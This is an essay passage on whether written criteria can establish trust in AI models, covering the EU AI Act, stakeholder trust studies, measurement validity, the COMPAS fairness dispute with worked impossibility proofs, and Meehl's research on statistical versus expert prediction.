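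A bank can test its model against the outcomes of the loans it has made. Suppose the model predicted that 80 of 2,000 borrowers (4%) would default, and 110 did. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance would rarely push the number above about 98, so the model is probably underestimating the risk. Whether the bank has to act depends on its own policy. If the policy is to recalibrate when defaults exceed the forecast by more than 25%, the bank should have acted once they passed 100. If the threshold is 50%, it can wait until they pass 120. Under the new guidance the bank sets this policy itself, and an outside assessor can check whether the bank followed it. This test doesn't cover the applicants the bank turned down.

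### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act wrongly equates a trustworthy system with one whose risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and concluded that this view is too simple. Whether people trust a system depends on much more than its official risk level, including what they think of the institution that uses it. People could therefore distrust a system that meets every requirement, or trust one that doesn't deserve it. Laux and colleagues also accuse the EU of overselling the law, because it hopes to produce public trust by regulating risk.

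A defender of the Act can reply that a regulator needs a threshold rather than an account of trust, because officials have to allow a product or stop it and can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether a model can be trustworthy at all. They also shouldn't decide by how people feel, since they might then ban a safe network because patients were uneasy about it or, worse, approve a dangerous one because patients liked it.

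Duenser and Douglas partly support this reply. They argue that no standard can guarantee trust. At best, a standard can encourage what they call procedural trust, in which people accept procedures as legitimate and rely on a company's compliance with them. Even this can backfire, since people may conclude that the company behaves well only because the rules require it.

The reply defends having a threshold well, but it is less convincing as a reason to call whatever passes "trustworthy". Fire inspectors also decide which risks are acceptable, and people don't take a fire certificate as proof that the landlord is trustworthy. A more modest label, such as "meets the EU's safety requirements", would let officials do the same job without suggesting to patients that they can stop asking questions.

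Who judges a risk acceptable also matters. A woman whose cancer goes undetected bears a risk that the manufacturer and an approval body judged acceptable, probably without consulting any patients. The imbalance is greater with a credit model, because the company that assesses the model may also profit from it. Regulators could reduce this problem without a theory of trust by giving patients, defendants and borrowers a say in setting the thresholds.

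## Why written criteria do not settle whether to trust a model

Regulators could ask patients, defendants and borrowers which risks they would accept, then turn the answers into written criteria. An inspector could check a model against these criteria without sharing the judgment of the people who use it. That would help people who can't assess a model themselves, such as a woman who knows only that her hospital approved the network that reads her mammogram.

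The case for relying entirely on codified criteria has four premises:

1. People can list everything that matters for trusting a model in a particular use.
2. They can measure every item on the list.
3. They can fix a passing score for each item in advance.
4. A model that passes on every item deserves trust.

If all four are true, checking a model against the list settles whether to trust it.

### What people would put on the list

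Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators about a planned model that would predict the chances of survival with an implanted heart pump for people with advanced heart failure. Patients and physicians had similar criteria for trusting it. Both mainly wanted accurate predictions based on data from relevant patients, and both gave some weight to endorsements from people they respected. Neither group worried much about opacity, and both were more interested in where the data came from than in how the model processed them.

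They agreed less on the details. Some physicians wanted about 70% accuracy, while others wanted 90% or more. A few patients trusted faith or hope rather than statistics, and others distrusted algorithms but couldn't explain why. It is hard to see what anyone could add to a list of criteria to satisfy either group of patients.

Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, also interviewed developers. They asked about software that uses data from phones and wearable sensors to draw conclusions about someone's mental health. The table shows how many of the 20 people in each group raised some of the criteria:

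| Criterion | Developers | Clinicians | Adolescents | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agrees with the person's own beliefs and experience | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Output agrees with other trusted sources | 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Evidence of accuracy and validation | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool supports clinicians and doesn't replace them | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

These numbers are small and come from open-ended interviews, and someone who didn't mention accuracy may still care about it. But agreement with a user's own beliefs is an awkward criterion however many people hold it. An inspector can't check it once for everybody because users believe different things, and users would never learn anything new from a model that always met it.

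People also differ on which criteria matter most. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, gave Americans a list of 12 values and asked them to pick the five most important for AI. Among 516 members of the public, 76% picked safety. The 140 AI practitioners surveyed picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness more often. Asked what developers should do if fairness and performance conflict, the public split almost evenly. Respondents overall favoured performance for a system that diagnoses disease and fairness for one that predicts whether people will repay a loan.

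Disagreement about which criteria matter most is harder to resolve than disagreement about which to include. A list could include every criterion that any group asks for, but a longer list has more criteria that can conflict.

### Measuring what matters

Some items on the list would concern things nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Social scientists call these constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that developers must use something observable in place of a construct, and argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between the two.

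Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied models that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the models predicted who would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than white patients with similar needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

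Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. An inspector can check for some signs of a bad measure, such as results that vary widely when nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York, scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a measure can also be wrong in the same way every time, and this check would miss it.

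Comparing a measure with others has a similar weakness. COMPAS, like the Public Safety Assessment, predicts new arrests rather than crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that predict arrests, but only because they share its fault. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that construct validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it rather than check it off.

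Lipton observes that developers can't directly optimise ethics or legality. He also argues that if people want an explanation of a model as well as its test results, they probably care about something the test results don't measure.

People learn much more from a written accuracy requirement for a mammogram network than from one for a court's risk score. Screening programmes eventually have records of who had cancer, which is close to what patients and doctors want the network to detect. Courts have records of who was arrested, but no better record of crime to compare them with.

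### The dispute over COMPAS

Even when people can measure two things well, they may not be able to require both. The best-known example is the dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined people who were scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The analysis treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, defined as a new arrest within two years.

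| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

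ProPublica considered COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of the people in each group who received one reoffended.

Both sides could point to the same table, but they disagreed about which rates should be equal. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the answer shouldn't depend on the defendant's race. A defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know how likely he was to get a high score anyway, and that shouldn't depend on his race either. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.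 Correcting it also changes the last row of the table but has little effect on the two rows above it.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two demands conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the score makes no false positives. The argument uses four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
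- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score calls low risk.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the score correctly labels Np(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so the number of false positives is Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

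FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both and the first is different. The false positive rates must therefore differ too. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
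| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk label | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in the other group.

In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. To remove the whole gap, Northpointe would have had to let a high-risk label mean a different chance of reoffending for each group, miss a different share of reoffenders in each group, or predict reoffending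 much better.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

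A short calculation shows why these conflict. Call the average score a for people who reoffend and b for people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

pa + (1 − p)b = p

which rearranges to b = p(1 − a + b). If a and b are the same for two groups with different values of p, this can hold for both only if b = 0 and a = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 100% and everyone else has 0%, so the predictions are perfect.

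The three conditions can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, at least one score always meets all three conditions, though it may be the useless one that gives everybody the same probability. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates would not avoid the conflict.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

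A court could use a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower rate makes the error rates almost equal. But the share of people labelled high-risk in that group who reoffend falls from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%. The lower cut-off identifies more reoffenders in that group, but also labels more people high-risk who would not have reoffended.

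Another option is to allow small differences. Suppose a score misses 30% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 45%, its PPVs are 78% and 74%. With base rates of 50% and 30%, they are 78% and 60%. If the rules allow a gap of five percentage points, the score passes in the first population and fails in the second. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real-world datasets that found plenty of models approximately fair by several conflicting measures. This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, with how near depending on how large a gap people will tolerate.

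Better predictions also help. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the weighted difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the weighted difference between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. The mean squared error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. For groups A and B above, the difference in group share is about 21 percentage points, because A makes up 62.5% of reoffenders and 41.7% of everyone else.

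Halving the mean squared error therefore halves the total on the left. A change that leaves the model's accuracy the same can only move unfairness from one kind to another, and a change that makes it less accurate increases the total. The total can understate the unfairness, though, because unfairness against one group can cancel out unfairness against the other.

Base rates can also change, since people may respond to how courts and lenders treat them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that, in theory, a decision rule can then achieve equal error rates and equal PPVs even for groups in very different circumstances. Chouldechova's equation implies that a rule that makes any false positives can do this only if the groups end up with the same base rate, which doesn't help a court that has to decide about a defendant before that happens.

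### Choosing what to require

Mathematics can't determine which kind of equality to require, because that depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk label. If the label added 12 months, then at the false positive rates in the Florida data, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not. If a high score led to help with housing or drug treatment instead, a false positive would do much less harm, and equal false positive rates would matter less.

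The cut-off for a high-risk label also depends on values. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone. If this ratio is r, it makes sense to flag a person whose probability of reoffending is above 1/(1 + r). The cut-off is 28% when r is 2.6 and about 6% when r is 15, so someone with a 20% probability of reoffending would be labelled high risk only under the higher estimate.

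People can set passing scores in advance, but they may have to give up one reasonable requirement to keep another. Once they have chosen, an inspector can check whether a model meets the requirements. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness measures are often about what fairness is. They want people to debate values openly, because putting the disagreement into mathematics makes it harder for those affected by a model to take part.

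### Models that pass every test

Even if people agree on the list, the measures and the passing scores, a model that passes might still be unfair in a way that nobody tested. For example, a lender might approve 60% of men and 60% of women, as its rules require. If half the applicants of each sex are over 50, it could meet that requirement by approving 60% of men in both age groups, but 75% of younger women and 45% of older women. A rule about age would catch this, but older women in rural areas might still do worse than older men there.

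Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that this problem is general. They treat a fairness criterion as a comparison of some average, such as the share of people approved, between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list will fail some criterion that is not on it. This is true even when the base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria does reduce the largest difference that can remain undetected.

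The theorem proves less about fairness than its authors suggest. It guarantees a measurable difference between the groups, but the difference could be small or harmless. Someone has to decide whether it matters, and the theorem provides no basis for that decision.

Written criteria can also stop working because people try to meet them, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Borrowers already manipulate their credit scores, and Lipton notes that FICO and Experian, a credit bureau, both acknowledge that this is possible. Companies that sell models could do something similar. If a hospital required an AUC of at least 0.9, a company selling the chest X-ray network could have passed with genuine results by testing it on patients from NIH and Mount Sinai together, although the network would have failed at either hospital alone.

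Regulators can respond by choosing the test data themselves and keeping it secret. This makes the rules much harder to game, but regulators have to keep looking for new ways companies might meet them without making better models.

### Decisions without a knowable right answer

A checklist is also limited when the decision itself is unclear. Benk and Sokol argue that matching people's trust to a model's trustworthiness assumes a right answer that people can know, a stable standard for judging the model, and an agreed description of the decision. They think researchers often turn large-world problems, where these assumptions may not hold, into artificial small-world problems where they do.

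The heart pump is a useful test of this argument, although the original argument does not use it. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving for two years with the pump. An inspector can check whether about 80% of similar patients survived that long. If they did, the patient has good reason to believe the estimate.

But she may still not know whether to have the operation. She might want to live long enough to see a grandchild born, or dread depending on a machine. Even if the pump keeps her alive, she can't compare that life with the one she would have had without it, so nobody can check afterwards whether she chose correctly. Her preferences may also change as she thinks about the choice, and Benk and Sokol point out that the advice itself can change them. If a tool presents the decision as one about survival, she may give survival more weight than she otherwise would have.

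Benk and Sokol add that more data may not remove this kind of uncertainty, though it can help people who know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Written criteria are still useful for checking the estimate. The patient can trust the survival figure without letting it determine her decision.

### Cases that the rules did not foresee

Some philosophers think that rules can't fully capture moral judgment, a view known as the uncodifiability thesis. John McDowell defended it in the 1979 article *Virtue and Reason*, arguing that however carefully people write a moral code, applying it mechanically will in some cases give a result they can see is wrong. McDowell thought that a good person recognises what such a case requires without deriving it from the code.

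A hypothetical rule requires mammogram networks to find the same share of cancers in every age group, to within five percentage points. Screening currently finds 75% of cancers in both younger and older women. A new network that would find 80% in younger women and 90% in older women fails the rule, even though both groups would be better off with it.

The regulators could add an exception for networks that improve detection in every group. The next network might raise detection to 90% for older women but only to 75.1% for younger women, because its developers didn't bother to collect enough images of them. It would qualify for the exception, but many people would think it shouldn't. The regulators can amend the rule again, but first they have to notice that it gave the wrong result, and they can't learn that from the rule itself.

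In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied McDowell's thesis to autonomous weapons. They argued that if moral judgment can't be reduced to rules, a machine that only follows rules can't exercise it. This argument is less convincing for a deep network, which learns from examples and has no list of moral rules. The thesis applies more strongly to the checklist people would use to approve the network, because a checklist is a set of written rules.

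Philosophers disagree about whether McDowell is right. Someone who thinks people should always do whatever produces the most well-being believes one rule covers every case. But to check a model against that rule, an inspector would have to make many difficult judgments about what is good for people. So even if morality follows a rule, that rule may not work as a codified criterion.

### Simple rules and expert judgment

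Defenders of checklists can accept all these problems and ask what the alternative is. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical methods, for outcomes such as success in training or reoffending on parole. The statistical methods matched or beat the experts in nearly every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than expert prediction. The experts often did just as well, but were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

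A rule treats the same information the same way every time, whereas people get tired or are swayed by a vivid detail. Meehl recognised that experts sometimes know something important that the rule leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, nobody should believe the formula. But experts can make such exceptions too often, as the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues seem to have done when they overrode a pretrial algorithm.

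This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects a checklist just because it is incomplete. A hospital buyer's intuition is also incomplete, and a confident salesperson can influence it. Hospitals could have discovered how poorly Epic's original sepsis model worked for them by following even a crude rule, such as testing every model on their own patients before using it. Replacing written criteria with personal judgment also does not remove the conflict between fairness requirements, because the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues covers human decisions too.

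The evidence doesn't directly show that using a checklist is a better way to judge models than asking experts, though, because Meehl compared ways of predicting what would happen to people. The statistical methods in his review also usually had weights fitted to past cases, whereas committees tend to choose the passing scores on a checklist. Researchers could test the claim by giving experts the sales documents for several models and asking them to predict which would do best in outside studies. They could then see whether applying a checklist to the same documents gave better predictions.

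Meehl's comparison also needs an outcome that everyone accepts as the test of who was right. Such an outcome exists for predictions of survival or loan repayment, and for how well a model will do in a new hospital. But no later event could show whether a court should have preferred equal false positive rates to equal PPVs, or how many needless recalls are worth one earlier cancer diagnosis. A written rule can make a court or hospital apply its answer consistently, but justifying that answer to a defendant or patient who thinks it is unjust requires a moral argument, which a record of accurate predictions doesn't provide.
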